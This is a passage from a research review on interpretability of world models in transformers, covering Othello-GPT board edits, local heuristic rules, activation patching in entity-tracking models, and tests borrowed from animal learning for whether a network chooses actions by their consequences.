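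Li, Nye and Andreas probed the models on both Alchemy and TextWorld, but made their edits only on synthetic Alchemy text. They replaced the human-written instructions with ones that follow a fixed template and fine-tuned the models on these, so that a program could check the output.

The researchers measured only the model's next instruction, and they scored it on whether it was possible, not on whether it served a goal. An instruction to drain the fifth beaker counts as correct whether or not there is a reason to drain it. Alchemy gives the models no goal, so a state-dependent response is enough to explain the result. TextWorld would have been a more interesting place to look for goal-directed behavior, because some of its transcripts came from a program that played the games perfectly. The researchers could have edited a key's location in the model's internal state and tested whether its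 next command was to go to the new location.

### Why an encoder makes the edit easier

In an encoder, a token's vector can depend on the whole input, including later tokens, so the description of a beaker at the start of the text can represent the effect of an instruction at the end. Decoder-only models, such as Othello-GPT and most current language models, don't let later tokens affect earlier ones. Such a model would compute identical vectors for the second beaker's description in both texts, because the texts differ only after that description, so copying the vectors from one text to the other would change nothing.

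The encoder also finishes before the decoder starts. The patch replaces vectors in the encoder's final output, and the decoder uses the same patched vectors for every word it writes. No encoder layer runs after the patch to restore the old contents, whereas a later layer did restore them in Othello-GPT. The unpatched vectors still come from the first text, but little in them conflicts with the patch because the other beakers' descriptions carry little information about the second beaker.

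In a decoder-only model, the relevant information moves to later positions as it passes through the layers. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained transformers to follow a row of objects through a series of shuffles. One mechanism they found combines neighbouring shuffles into larger and larger blocks. With eight shuffles, an idealized version works like this:

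| Stage | Longest block at any position | Positions to patch, from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 shuffle | 1 |
| After one step | 2 shuffles | 2 |
| After two steps | 4 shuffles | 4 |
| After three steps | 8 shuffles | 8 |

The last column shows how much of the sequence a researcher has to copy from another run to change the effect of the first shuffle on the final order. Copying one position is enough at the input, but by the end the researcher has to copy all eight. The intermediate vectors are also hard to edit because they may not contain a current state. The vector for a block covering shuffles five to eight represents how those four shuffles rearrange the objects, whatever order they were in before, and doesn't represent the order itself. The researchers found no sign that the models update the state one shuffle at a time.

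Where an edit is made also matters in CodeLlama-13B, a larger decoder-only model. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) reports that editing the model's internal mark for an object's removal was ineffective at the token that names the box, but editing it at the object's own token succeeded at about the same rate throughout the text. Decoder-only models can still track objects well. In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) found human-level tracking in a model with 410 million parameters.

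### Later edits in programs and written-out states

Some later studies look like successors to the beaker experiment but don't edit the world state. In *SelfIE*, Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024) also used TextWorld, with a much larger model, LLaMA-2-70B-Chat. They inserted the model's vectors for an object into a second prompt, which asked the model to choose between two descriptions of the object's state. This recovered 60% to 80% of the states, but they did not change a state to see what the model would do in the game.

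Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, trained a model to write programs that steer a robot around a grid. Their probes could partly read the robot's position and direction after each command from the model's activations. Jin and Rinard then changed what the commands mean, for example by swapping left and right turns, and trained new probes to read the resulting positions from the same activations. The new probes did worse, which suggests that the model represents the effects of the original commands and not just a list of them. The paper calls this change an "intervention", but it leaves the model's activations and outputs unchanged, so the experiment can't show that the model uses this information.

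*How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (Wu, Geiger and Millière, 2025) reports edits that did change the output of a small decoder-only transformer trained from scratch. The model reads 17-line programs that assign numbers to variables or copy one variable to another, and it has to give the final value of one variable. One such program might contain the lines b = 8, q = b and z = q and end with a query for z. The researchers ran a second version with another number in place of 8 and copied activations from that run into the original one. At the right place and layer, this patch made the model output the new number. In early layers the right place is the 8 itself, and in later layers it moves along the chain of variables toward the end of the program. In some programs, however, the number goes straight to the end, because the model still uses a shortcut from early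 in training that favours numbers in the first lines.

This patch shows that the answer depends on the represented value, but the model only has to pass the value along. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), Shih, Winnicki and Darve tested whether a model would compute something new from an edited state. They fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter decoder-only models to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. One version of the task is equivalent to turning and flipping a square, which has eight possible positions. Counting the moves of each type determines all but one bit of the position. That bit depends on the order of the moves and distinguishes two positions half a turn apart.

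The researchers edited this bit by adding a vector to the residual stream at the token that states it. The token stayed the same, so the text still gave the old position. If the model uses the edited position, it should apply the next move to that position and write the result. It did so in 91% of cases for the square and in 80% for a second set of eight states with different rules. Comparable edits in random directions produced the expected result in about 2% of cases.

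The edit might still have worked by pushing the model toward a particular answer. To rule this out, Shih and colleagues kept the edited position and changed the next move, and the model's answer usually changed to match. The beaker experiment has no such control. In the square experiment, when the model wrote the positions itself, about 86% of its answers still followed the edited position at each of the next three steps.

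An edit in a single layer works well in this decoder-only model, which may be surprising given the same researchers' results on two ordinary word tasks, including translation from English to Spanish. There, replacing one layer's activations at the last token had less than 2% of the effect of replacing them in all remaining layers. The single-layer edit probably works better here because the fine-tuned models write down each state, so later tokens can read it from a fixed place, much as BART's decoder reads a beaker's description. Each move still leads to exactly one correct next state, so the model has no alternatives to choose between.

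## The case that the model runs on many local rules

The Othello edits show that the network's moves depend on its internal board, but they don't show how the network computes moves from that board. In the worked example, changing the white disc on C3 to black made C2 illegal and F6 legal. This result could come from a single procedure that applies the rules of Othello to the whole board, or from many detectors that each respond to one short line of squares. With detectors, the one for "C2 empty, C3 theirs, C4 mine" would switch off, and the one for "F6 empty, E5 and D4 theirs, C3 mine" would switch on. The detectors for the other three moves wouldn't change, and no part of the network would need to represent the game as a whole.

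Othello-GPT could plausibly run on many local rules because legality in Othello is local. A move is legal if at least one line from its square has the right pattern of discs. A move at the corner A1, for example, can trap between one and six discs along the row, the column or the diagonal, so 18 patterns make it legal. The whole board has 1,036 such patterns. A neuron computes a weighted sum of the residual stream and, if the sum is high enough, adds its own vector to the stream. Othello-GPT has 2,048 neurons in each of its eight layers, or 16,384 in total, which is more than enough for every pattern to have its own detector.

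### A bag of heuristics

Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, looked for such detectors. They asked how the network computes the board from the moves, and then the legal moves from the board.

Lin and colleagues' clearest example from the Othello model is a second-layer neuron that implements a rule: if the latest move was A4, and B4 and C4 are full, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the player who just moved. A first-layer neuron suppresses this neuron if B4 doesn't appear in the move list before A4. The rule doesn't apply to the same pattern elsewhere on the board. It can also be wrong, because it checks that B4 and C4 are full but not whose discs they hold. When it gets a square wrong, the network needs more layers to correct the error. Lin and colleagues found that the probes' readings of many squares rise and fall repeatedly over the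 first five layers, as you would expect if the network adds up many rules that are usually right.

They found 610 neurons that are each active almost exactly when the board contains one of a small group of patterns that all make the same move legal. On 60,000 boards, each of these neurons scored above 0.99 on a measure of accuracy that penalizes both false alarms and misses. Neurons of this kind in just three of the layers cover 75.2% of the 1,036 patterns. Coverage rises to 90.6% if the threshold is lowered to 0.9 and neurons are allowed to respond to patterns for more than one move.

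Lin and colleagues then switched these neurons off one at a time. In the middle layers, this lowered the probability of the neuron's own move by 1.5% on average and changed the probabilities of other squares by only 0.03%. The effect is specific but small, so no single neuron is essential. In the last layer, switching a neuron off raised the probability of its move by 15%. These neurons normally lower the probability of legal moves, perhaps because training on random games rewards the network for spreading its probability evenly. Other neurons respond mainly to how many moves have been played, which is useful because edge and corner squares are more often legal late in the game.

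The researchers' best guess is that the network's algorithm is a bag of independent heuristics, although they could not rule out that it also learned a single compact algorithm. A commenter on the post objected that this contrast may be misleading, because an ordinary program for finding legal moves also runs as a long series of local checks. If a parallel machine did all the checks at once, they would look like a heap of unrelated rules. The commenter suggests asking whether a short description could generate all the rules.

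The patterns for legal moves nearly reduce to one rule: an empty square, then one or more of theirs, then one of mine. Applied to every square and direction, it generates all 1,036 patterns. The A4 rule is a better example of a heuristic because it leaves out a condition that the rules of Othello require. But one commenter points out that a transformer may have few alternatives to heuristics, since its early layers can't use the board a late layer finishes for one move to compute the board after the next. The network has to work from partly computed boards, and rules that are probably right may be close to the best that eight layers can do.

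### Switching off the rules for one line

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* extends this search to whole layers. For each neuron, the researchers trained a decision tree to predict how active the neuron would be. Each prediction depends on the answers to at most four yes-or-no questions about the position, such as whether E2 holds an opponent's disc. In the sixth layer, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

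The network still predicted legal moves accurately when the researchers replaced these neurons with the outputs of their trees, but its accuracy dropped sharply when they removed the neurons, especially in the sixth and seventh layers. The trees therefore capture most of what these neurons contribute.

A finer experiment tested whether the rules are as narrow as they look. For each of the 60 playable squares, the researchers chose two lines that can make a move there legal, one diagonal and one straight. They switched off the neurons whose trees respond to one line, then compared positions where the move depends on that line with positions where it depends on the other. If the network used one procedure to check every line, the damage should be about equal in both sets.

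| | Move depends on the disabled line | Move depends on the other line |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in the move's probability, all squares | 0.057 | 0.031 |
| Probability falls below 10% of its original value, all squares | 28.7% of positions | 9.4% |
| The same, without the 12 playable squares nearest the centre | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Probability falls below 1% of its original value, without those squares | 7.7% | 0.8% |

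The damage is clearly greater for the disabled line, which is good evidence for separate rules, but the size of the difference depends on the measure. The paper's summary puts it at roughly five to ten times, which holds only for the strictest measures on the outer squares. The average fall in probability is less than twice as large.

The network also kept most of its ability. Even on the outer squares, the move kept more than a tenth of its original probability in about two thirds of the positions. Across all squares, the share of positions in which the network's top predictions were all legal fell only from 99.996% to 99.4%. The paper concludes that other mechanisms must contribute. It mentions one possibility from Maar's *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (2025), which describes circuits that pass changes of ownership along from move to move. These circuits are not local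 rules of the kind a small decision tree can express.

### Legal moves before the correct board

In some late-game positions, the correct moves appear in an earlier layer than the correct board, which also fits this reading. Nanda and colleagues found these positions by applying their probes after every layer to see when all 64 squares were first right, and by applying the network's final output step to each layer to see what it would predict if it stopped there. The pattern began at about move 30 and became more common as the game went on.

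Finding the legal moves may not require all 64 squares, so the researchers repeated the analysis with two looser standards. One required 90% of the board to be right, and the other required only the squares that make the legal moves playable. The model still often got the legal moves right before the board met these standards.

The network may use shortcuts late in a game, when few squares are empty and an empty square is more likely to be a legal move. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it could combine the fact that a square is empty with something simple, such as whether the player's own discs surround it. The network can already make rough guesses in its early layers. After the first layer, its top move is illegal in 21.5% of positions, compared with 85.6% for an untrained network. The trained network's rate falls to 4.9% after the fifth layer and 0.1% after the eighth.

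But board edits still work late in the game. A shortcut that bypassed the internal board completely would have kept predicting the old moves. Nanda and colleagues propose that the network either has several circuits for the same task or makes a quick guess in the early layers and corrects it later using the board.

The edit can't show how much of the board the network uses, though. The researchers added their vector in every layer, so they also changed the input to any shortcut that uses the "mine" or "empty" directions of a few squares. The result shows that the moves depend on these directions even late in the game, but a network that uses only two or three squares could produce the same result.

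The network is also least reliable late in the game. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) found that the total probability it gives to illegal moves rises through the game, reaching 7.1% at move 58. Li and colleagues' much lower error rate counts only the top prediction. Rules of thumb that fail on crowded boards would explain the rise, but so would a less accurate internal board, and the probes do become less accurate toward the end of the game.

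### Different games that reach the same board

Researchers can also look for a unified model of the game by ignoring the activations and testing behaviour over many moves. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, explain why single moves are a weak test. They describe a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which play continues until the board is full. A model that always gives each column the same probability uses no information about the board, yet its moves are legal in more than 99% of states.

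The researchers therefore compared longer continuations. If two games reach the same board, a model that tracks the board should allow the same continuations after both. They sampled 30 continuations after one game, and the pair passed only if the model gave every move in them a probability above 1% after the other game. They also took pairs of different boards and checked whether the model allowed different continuations where the rules do. In a third test, the detour test, they let the model play but replaced some of its moves with other legal ones, either random moves or the ones it gave the lowest probability.

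They ran these tests on the two networks that Li and colleagues had trained, one on random games and the other on championship games.

| | Random games | Championship games |
|---|---|---|
| Same board, same continuations | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Share of the model's distinctions between boards that are real | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| Share of real distinctions that the model makes | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| Fully legal games without detours | 100% | 100% |
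| Fully legal games, 1% of moves replaced at random | 99% | 66% |
| Fully legal games, 10% of moves replaced at random | 97% | 5% |
| Fully legal games, 50% replaced by the least likely moves | 97% | 0% |

The championship network behaves as we would expect if it had learned local rules that fit only typical games. Its score of zero on the first test is partly unfair, because a network trained on expert play also gives low probability to legal but bad moves. The detour test doesn't have this problem, because the network fails it by making illegal moves. However, the championship network saw far fewer games, so its failure may be due as much to the amount of data as to the kind.

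The network trained on random games passed all the tests, and researchers made the successful edits on that same network. If it runs on local rules, those rules must work together well enough to handle boards that the moves it rates most likely would rarely produce.

Later work has made failures on these tests harder to interpret. Vafa and colleagues had also trained transformers on taxi rides through Manhattan. The one trained on random routes nearly always predicted a legal turn but scored only 0.50 on the first test, and a map reconstructed from its routes contained impossible streets. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the same network and found an accurate map. They edited the network's internal representation of its position, changing it from one intersection next to the destination to another. The network then predicted the right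 turn for the new position in 93% of cases, compared with 0% without the edit and 8% when they used random intersections.

The researchers trace the model's failures to losing its place on the map. On long rides far from the destination, the activations for the current intersection weaken, and those for other intersections interfere. In 94 pairs of routes that failed the first test, a probe still read the correct intersection at the end of both routes. When they strengthened the correct position after every move, the score on that test rose from 0.52 to 0.69, and success on detours rose from 63% to 72%. Training a network to predict its own next internal state as well as the next turn also helps, and reached 0.71 in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025).

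However, a poor internal board is probably at least part of the championship network's trouble. Beckmann and colleagues also examined a taxi network trained only on shortest paths. They could reliably decode its position at only 12.7% of intersections, compared with 99.6% for the network trained on random routes, and it completed none of the detours. The championship network also learned from purposeful play, and probes read its board less accurately than that of the network trained on random games.

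Two other results favour local rules more directly. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an Othello model to output the board. The model often recovered only enough of the board to work out the legal moves, and it tended to confuse boards that have the same legal moves. But Beckmann and colleagues found something similar in the taxi network, which has an accurate map even though it represents intersections with the same legal turns by similar vectors.

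The other result comes from chess. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 models and played against them with legal moves chosen to provoke illegal replies. Every model could be made to reply illegally, and the strongest attack succeeded almost every time against most of them. In one of the attacks, on models with the three largest training sets, more than 80% of the illegal replies were illegal even on the board that a probe read from the model, so the model seems to have had the right board and still made an illegal move. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that in most of their models the decoded board has little causal influence on the moves. However, they read the board only from the last layer, when no layers remain to compute a move from it, and they did not edit it. Their result is therefore weak evidence about whether earlier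 layers use a board.

### Rules that read a board and rules without one

A model could use both local rules and an internal board, because all the rules may get their information from the same board. An invented game with three squares in a row, P, Q and R, illustrates what a test of this would require. A move at P is legal if P is empty, the opponent holds Q and the player to move holds R. A move at R is legal if R is empty, the opponent holds Q and the player to move holds P. Both rules therefore depend on the contents of Q.

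If a network's rules led straight from the list of moves to a prediction, with no record of what Q contains, editing Q would be impossible. The Othello edits succeeded, so Othello-GPT doesn't work only in this way.

A network without a shared board could still have a separate record of Q for each rule. The rule for P would work out the contents of Q from the move list, and the rule for R would do the same independently. The usual edit can't distinguish this network from one in which both rules use a single record. A probe trained to read Q picks up everything that varies with Q, including both separate records, so adding its vector changes both, and the predictions come out right in either network.

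A more informative edit would start from one rule. The researcher would take positions where the legality of P depends on Q and search a middle layer for the smallest activation change that stops the network from predicting P. She would then make the same change in positions where the legality of R depends on Q.

| | Edit built from a probe for Q | Edit built from the rule for P |
|---|---|---|
| Both rules read one record | P and R both respond | P and R both respond |
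| Each rule has a private record | P and R both respond | only P responds |

If R changes, the rules very probably share a record. If R doesn't change, that is weaker evidence that they keep separate records, because the search may have lowered the probability of P without changing Q.

The existing evidence is less direct, but most of it points to a shared board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* describes an experiment that removed from the sixth layer's output the directions a probe uses to read a square, then trained a new probe on the rest. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, which is chance level for three possible contents. The removal would also erase private records that always agreed, so the result is mainly evidence against records that sometimes disagree, as those kept by separate rules of thumb presumably would.

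The same paper reports that decision trees predict the neurons' activity about as well from the probes' readings as from the true board. The trees also tend to select the squares whose probe directions match a neuron's input weights, which suggests that the neurons respond to the same directions that researchers edit. *MetaOthello* adds evidence from networks trained on two versions of the game at once. Board probes trained on one version can be used to make edits in the other, and a separate circuit determines which rules apply where the two conflict.

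Othello-GPT therefore probably uses local rules both to build a shared internal representation of the board and to make predictions from it. Rules in the early layers compute the board from the moves, often with mistakes that later layers correct, and pattern detectors in the later layers turn the board into predictions. Late in the game, some of those predictions seem to need only a few squares.

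## The case that responding to a state is not choosing by consequences

The board edits test only how Othello-GPT's output depends on the present board, whether it computes its moves with one procedure or with hundreds of pattern detectors. In principle, a table could list each player's legal moves for every way of filling the 64 squares, about 3.4 × 10³⁰ in all. Looking up an edited board would give the moves that are legal on it, so the table would pass every board-edit test, even on boards that no game can reach. A network of this size can't contain such a table, but the comparison shows that a model can score perfectly by computing the right function of the board, without predicting what any move would bring about.

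Training on random games also gave the network no reason to favor one outcome over another. In the worked example, the best prediction is 25% each for C2, D3, E6 and F5, even if one of these moves wins the game and another loses it. Legality in Othello arguably does concern consequences, because a move is legal only if it would flip a disc. The network might therefore work out the flips for each possible move, although it could instead check for a line of the right kind. Even if it did work out the flips, comparing them would not improve its predictions, because a move that flips one disc is as legal as a move that flips six.

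This objection does not affect the other claims about the board. For example, *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* defines understanding as having an adequate internal model that supports reliable predictions, and a system can have such a model without choosing anything.

### Tests from animal learning

Psychologists face a similar problem with a rat that presses a lever for food, since the press may be goal-directed or habitual. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson, in a definition quoted in *Goal-Directed and Habitual Processes*, calls an action goal-directed if it depends on a representation of the causal link between action and outcome and a representation of the outcome's current value. Dickinson and Pérez, in *Actions and Habits*, call these requirements the belief criterion and the desire criterion, and habits fail at least one of them.

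Outcome devaluation tests the desire criterion. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes the first such experiment to use illness, which Adams and Dickinson reported in 1981. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets. The researchers then paired the pellets with an injection that made the rats ill, until they ate fewer pellets. A control group had the pellets and the illness at separate times. In the final test, the lever produced no pellets, and the rats that had learned to associate pellets with illness pressed it less than the control group did.

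Leaving pellets out of the final test was essential because it kept the rats from learning during the test that pressing now led to something unpleasant. They had to combine what they knew about the lever with what they had later learned about the pellets.

Contingency degradation changes the link between an action and its outcome without changing the outcome's value. Balleine, in *Corticostriatal Intrusions*, describes it with two probabilities, that of the outcome after the action, p(O|A), and that of the outcome without the action, p(O|no A). Suppose a rat's press brings a pellet one time in ten. Researchers then add free pellets until a pellet is just as likely to arrive without a press. The pellets are as good as before and follow presses as often, but pressing no longer makes a pellet more likely, so a rat that presses to get pellets should stop.

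These tests can show that identical lever presses come from two different mechanisms. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) reviews evidence that moderately trained rats press a lever less after the food it delivers is devalued, whereas extensively trained rats with one lever and one food keep pressing. Rats with damage to one brain region stay sensitive to the food's value even after extensive training, while damage to another region makes newly learned pressing insensitive to it.

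A rat that keeps pressing is harder to interpret. Balleine and colleagues trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in sequence for sugar water and then made them ill once. The next day, the rats performed the second action less often but the first just as often. In another experiment, rats that had tasted the sugar water again before the test also cut back on the first action. The first action did depend on the value of the sugar water, but the new value affected it only after the rats had tasted the sugar water again. Similarly, an edit to a network's goals could fail because it misses the representation of value that the choice depends on.

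### Three edits to a small world

Daw and colleagues explain the two kinds of pressing as two ways to compute an action's value, meaning the reward it will eventually bring. A model-free system caches one number for each action in each situation, with no record of the outcome that the number came from. This takes little computation, but the number doesn't change when the outcome becomes less valuable. A model-based system predicts what each step leads to, chains these predictions together and adds up the reward at the time of the decision. This search adjusts at once when an outcome loses value, but it takes time and memory, and its errors grow with the number of steps.

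The successor representation lies between the two. It caches predictions of where the system will end up, and keeps them separate from the rewards. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* defines it as

M(s, s′) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ I(sₜ = s′) | s₀ = s ].

M(s, s′) is the expected number of visits to situation s′ after starting in s, with later visits given less weight by γ. I is 1 if the system is in s′ at step t and 0 otherwise. If R(s′) is the reward in s′, the value of s is the sum of M(s, s′)R(s′) over all s′.

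An invented example shows how the three differ. A system stands in room A. The left door leads to a red corridor, which ends at an apple worth 1. The right door leads to a blue corridor, which ends at an empty plate worth 0. In room B the doors are reversed, so the right door leads to the red corridor and the apple.

All three systems go left in room A. The cached policy (a policy is a rule for choosing actions in each situation) stores 1 for left and 0 for right. The successor representation stores a prediction that going left from room A ends at the apple, and multiplies this by the apple's value to get 1 × 1 = 1. The planner, the model-based system, steps from the left door to the red corridor to the apple and also gets 1.

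Suppose a researcher edits one represented fact at a time. She changes the system's location to room B, swaps the ends of the corridors, or makes the apple rotten and worth −1. The table shows where each system goes, with the values it computes for left and right in brackets.

| Edit | Cached values | Successor representation | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | left (1, 0) | left (1, 0) | left (1, 0) |
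| Location: room B instead of A | right (0, 1) | right (0, 1) | right (0, 1) |
| Corridor ends swapped | left (1, 0) | left (1, 0) | right (0, 1) |
| Apple worth −1 | left (1, 0) | right (−1, 0) | right (−1, 0) |
| Ends swapped and apple worth −1 | left (1, 0) | right (−1, 0) | left (0, −1) |

The edits to Othello boards and beakers are like the change of location, to which all three systems respond correctly. A list that contained only "room A: left" and "room B: right" would also respond correctly. The other edits distinguish the systems.

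The successor representation fails when the ends of the corridors change because it has a separate prediction for each starting point. The edit changes the prediction from the red corridor but not the earlier one from room A, which the system revises only when it walks through again. The planner has no such long-range prediction to revise.

The double edit in the last row guards against a false positive. An edit might push a network toward "right" regardless of what the network represents about corridors and apples. Each edit alone would then produce the planner's answer, but the two together would push the network further toward "right". A planner goes back to the left, because the right door now leads to a rotten apple. The cached policy also goes left in this row, but only because neither edit affects it, so the researcher has to compare all the rows to distinguish it from a planner.

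In this report's terms, the cached policy gives a state-dependent response. It compares numbers without predicting what either action leads to. The successor representation is a borderline case because it compares predicted outcomes, but some of its predictions may be out of date.

People seem to use a mix of methods. They change their choices after both kinds of revaluation, but more reliably when the rewards change than when the links between steps change. This pattern fits people relying partly on the successor representation, but a planner that learns new links slowly could also produce it. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* simulates such a planner, with a learning rate of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for links, and compares it with human choices.

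A further test, policy revaluation, distinguishes a slow-learning planner from a successor representation. Only a reward changes, but the change makes a different choice best halfway along the route. The planner still chooses correctly because the links are the same. The successor representation fails because its predictions are based on the old halfway choice. Experiments on networks will need a similar check, because a network that responds to an edited reward but not to an edited link may rely on stored predictions, or the edit to the link may have been too weak.

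### A causal definition of an agent

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, turn the same idea into a definition. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and on the other side otherwise. There is cheese on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The chance of reaching the cheese by choosing right is

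pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70,

and by choosing left it is 0.30. If the cheese is usually on the left instead (q = 0.1), the two numbers trade places, and a mouse that knows about the change will go left. It will also go left if the cheese stays where it was but the ice gets so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the wrong side (p = 0.25).

Kenton and colleagues distinguish between changing the value of a variable and changing the mechanism that determines it. Putting the mouse on the left square in one trial changes a value, while making the ice more slippery in every trial changes a mechanism, because it alters what the mouse's choices lead to. A board edit that puts a black disc on C3 changes a value but leaves the rules and the aim of the game as they were, so by their definition of an agent, it can't show that a network is one.

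The definition also rules out simply turning toward the smell of the cheese. Suppose p is 0.5, so the mouse has a 0.5 chance of reaching the cheese whichever side it chooses, wherever the cheese is likely to be. A mouse that chooses by consequences then has no reason to switch sides when the cheese moves, but one that just turns toward the smell will still switch. Kenton and colleagues count a variable as a decision only if it stops responding to the outcome once it has no effects. Dickinson and Pérez similarly require that a change in the outcome's value affect behaviour through the link between action and outcome.

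A thermostat fails the test because, if someone replaces the heater with a cooler, it will still switch the cooler on when the room is cold. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They say the same of most policies trained by reward. The training process adapts to a changed environment, but the finished policy generally doesn't, because its weights no longer change.

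Othello-GPT's weights are fixed and its input contains only moves, so there is no direct way to give it a new rule or aim. Retraining it on games with different rules would change its predictions, but because it would be imitating different games, not because its predictions would have different effects.

However, some networks with fixed weights might still choose by consequences. If a prompt tells a language model that the left door now leads to an empty plate, the same weights may produce a different answer, but it takes an experiment to find out whether they do.

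The definition also covers more than model-based choice. It allows the mouse to learn about the change through repeated trials, so a system that slowly relearns its cached values can count as an agent. Devaluation tests without feedback prevent this relearning, so they better show whether a system compares predicted outcomes.

### Decodable values that don't decide the action

Unlike Othello-GPT, language model agents have goals, and their actions differ in how well they serve those goals. Finding the values of possible actions inside such a model would not be enough to show model-based choice, because these values, like a board state, can be decodable without determining the output.

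In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested three language models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on a task in a five-by-five grid. At each step the model saw only the adjacent squares, with earlier observations kept in memory, and chose one of four directions. The researchers calculated how far from its goal each move would leave the model and trained a linear probe to read these distances from its activations.

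The probe nearly always ranked the best move first, and it did well even where obstacles required a detour and straight-line distance was misleading. In 34% to 58% of states, depending on the model, the probe identified the best move but the model chose a worse one. The model chose the best move when the probe had missed it in at most 1.8% of states. In a simulated web shop, where the researchers estimated the value of a click from 40 sampled continuations, the models chose the worse option in 40% to 44% of cases even though the probe had identified the better one.

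Edits along the probe's direction had only limited and inconsistent effects. Luo and colleagues conclude that the models represent the values of actions without reliably using them. The probe may instead combine facts that the models never combine themselves, such as the positions of the goal and the obstacles. Either way, decoding a ranking of actions from a model is not enough to show that the model uses that ranking to choose.

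Researchers can also test whether outcomes matter to a model by looking only at its behaviour. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), seven language models wrote texts such as essays and grant abstracts in response to pairs of prompts that set the same task and differed only in what would happen if the text succeeded, for instance whose lives it would save. Judges who didn't know the consequences then compared the texts to see whether the models did better work for the outcomes they valued more. The paper describes a gap between how much the models valued the outcomes and how they behaved. Like devaluation, the design changes the outcome and keeps the task the same. However, a model might also fail this test because it can't vary the quality of its writing much.

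### Predicting someone who chooses

The random games contain no strategy to imitate, but much of the text that language models learn from was written by people who think about consequences. If a text describes a player who likes apples, stands in room A and knows where the corridors lead, predicting the player's next step may require working out which step the player would prefer.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) supports this reply. It argues that a capable language model can't simulate only the author of a text, because what people write depends on other people and on the objects around them. It predicts that such models will represent the immediate surroundings of the people who write the text in more detail than distant parts of the world. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) adds that an ideal predictor would also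 simulate the author's mind. It mentions an experiment in which a model simulated an expert who simulated a child who simulated a friend.

If this is right, a model that predicts the player with the apple well might contain a planner. Predicting only the next word doesn't rule this out, because a description of the task leaves open how the model performs it. Millière and Buckner call the argument that it does the Redescription Fallacy. They also warn against the opposite mistake, since a model may match human performance by memorizing patterns and interpolating between them. For example, it may have learned only that players in room A usually go left.

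Edits could help decide between these possibilities. *Heads or Tails* (2025) holds that simulation requires causal consistency between a simulator and the system it simulates. So if a network simulates the player's choice, editing its representation of the player's situation to make the apple rotten should change the step it predicts in the same way that a rotten apple would change the player's own step. A network that simulates a planner this way would pass every row of the table, as would a planner that wants the apple for itself.

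To test whether a network is predicting the text or choosing its output to get the apple, we need a case where the two lead to different outputs. Suppose the text says that someone swapped what was at the two ends of the corridor while the player was asleep. The player still expects the apple on the left, so a network that predicts the text well will write "left", while one that used its output to get the apple would write "right".

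Another approach is to change the effects of the network's own words. Suppose the operators remove a real apple whenever the network writes "left", but the story stays the same. A predictor will still write "left", because the player would go left. A network that knows about the arrangement and chooses its words to keep the apple will write something else. The definition by Kenton and colleagues requires this kind of change, one that alters the effects of the network's own output. The edits in the table, when applied to a simulated player, alter only the effects of the player's steps.

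*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) makes a related distinction between the simulator, which is the model together with the process that samples its words, and the characters it produces. A character can appear to have goals, but according to the paper, it is inappropriate to ascribe them to the system that plays the character. But the difference between role-playing an agent and acting for oneself "starts to look a little moot", in the paper's words, when the system can, for example, send email.

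The difference between the network and the character it writes seems to matter less if a program carries out every step the network writes. The network's outputs then have the same effects as the character's actions, and a comparison made on the character's behalf determines what happens in the world. But the difference still matters because the character's goals depend on the text. If the same network continues a story about someone who hates apples, it should write that the character goes right. A network with a goal of its own would tend to pursue that goal whichever character it was playing.

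### Does the championship network choose?

Expert Othello players think ahead, so the network trained on championship games is a natural place to look for a simulated chooser, but the results so far don't show that the network thinks ahead. Opponents can never flip a disc in a corner, so experts usually take corners when they can. A network could predict many of these experts' moves from a stored preference for corners, without computing what happens next. A large collection of such preferences could also explain the championship network's complicated latent saliency maps.

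Even if ordinary board edits worked perfectly on this network, they couldn't show whether it chooses moves by their consequences. When the rules and the aim are fixed, the board and the player to move determine which moves are best as well as which are legal. A lookup table from boards to expert moves would therefore pass the editing test, just as the table of legal moves does.

Changing the aim so that the player with the fewest discs wins would be the equivalent of making the apple rotten. The legal moves would stay the same, but many good moves would become bad ones. But the network learned only from players who wanted the most discs. Nothing in its training required it to represent this aim as something that could vary, so researchers might find nothing to edit.

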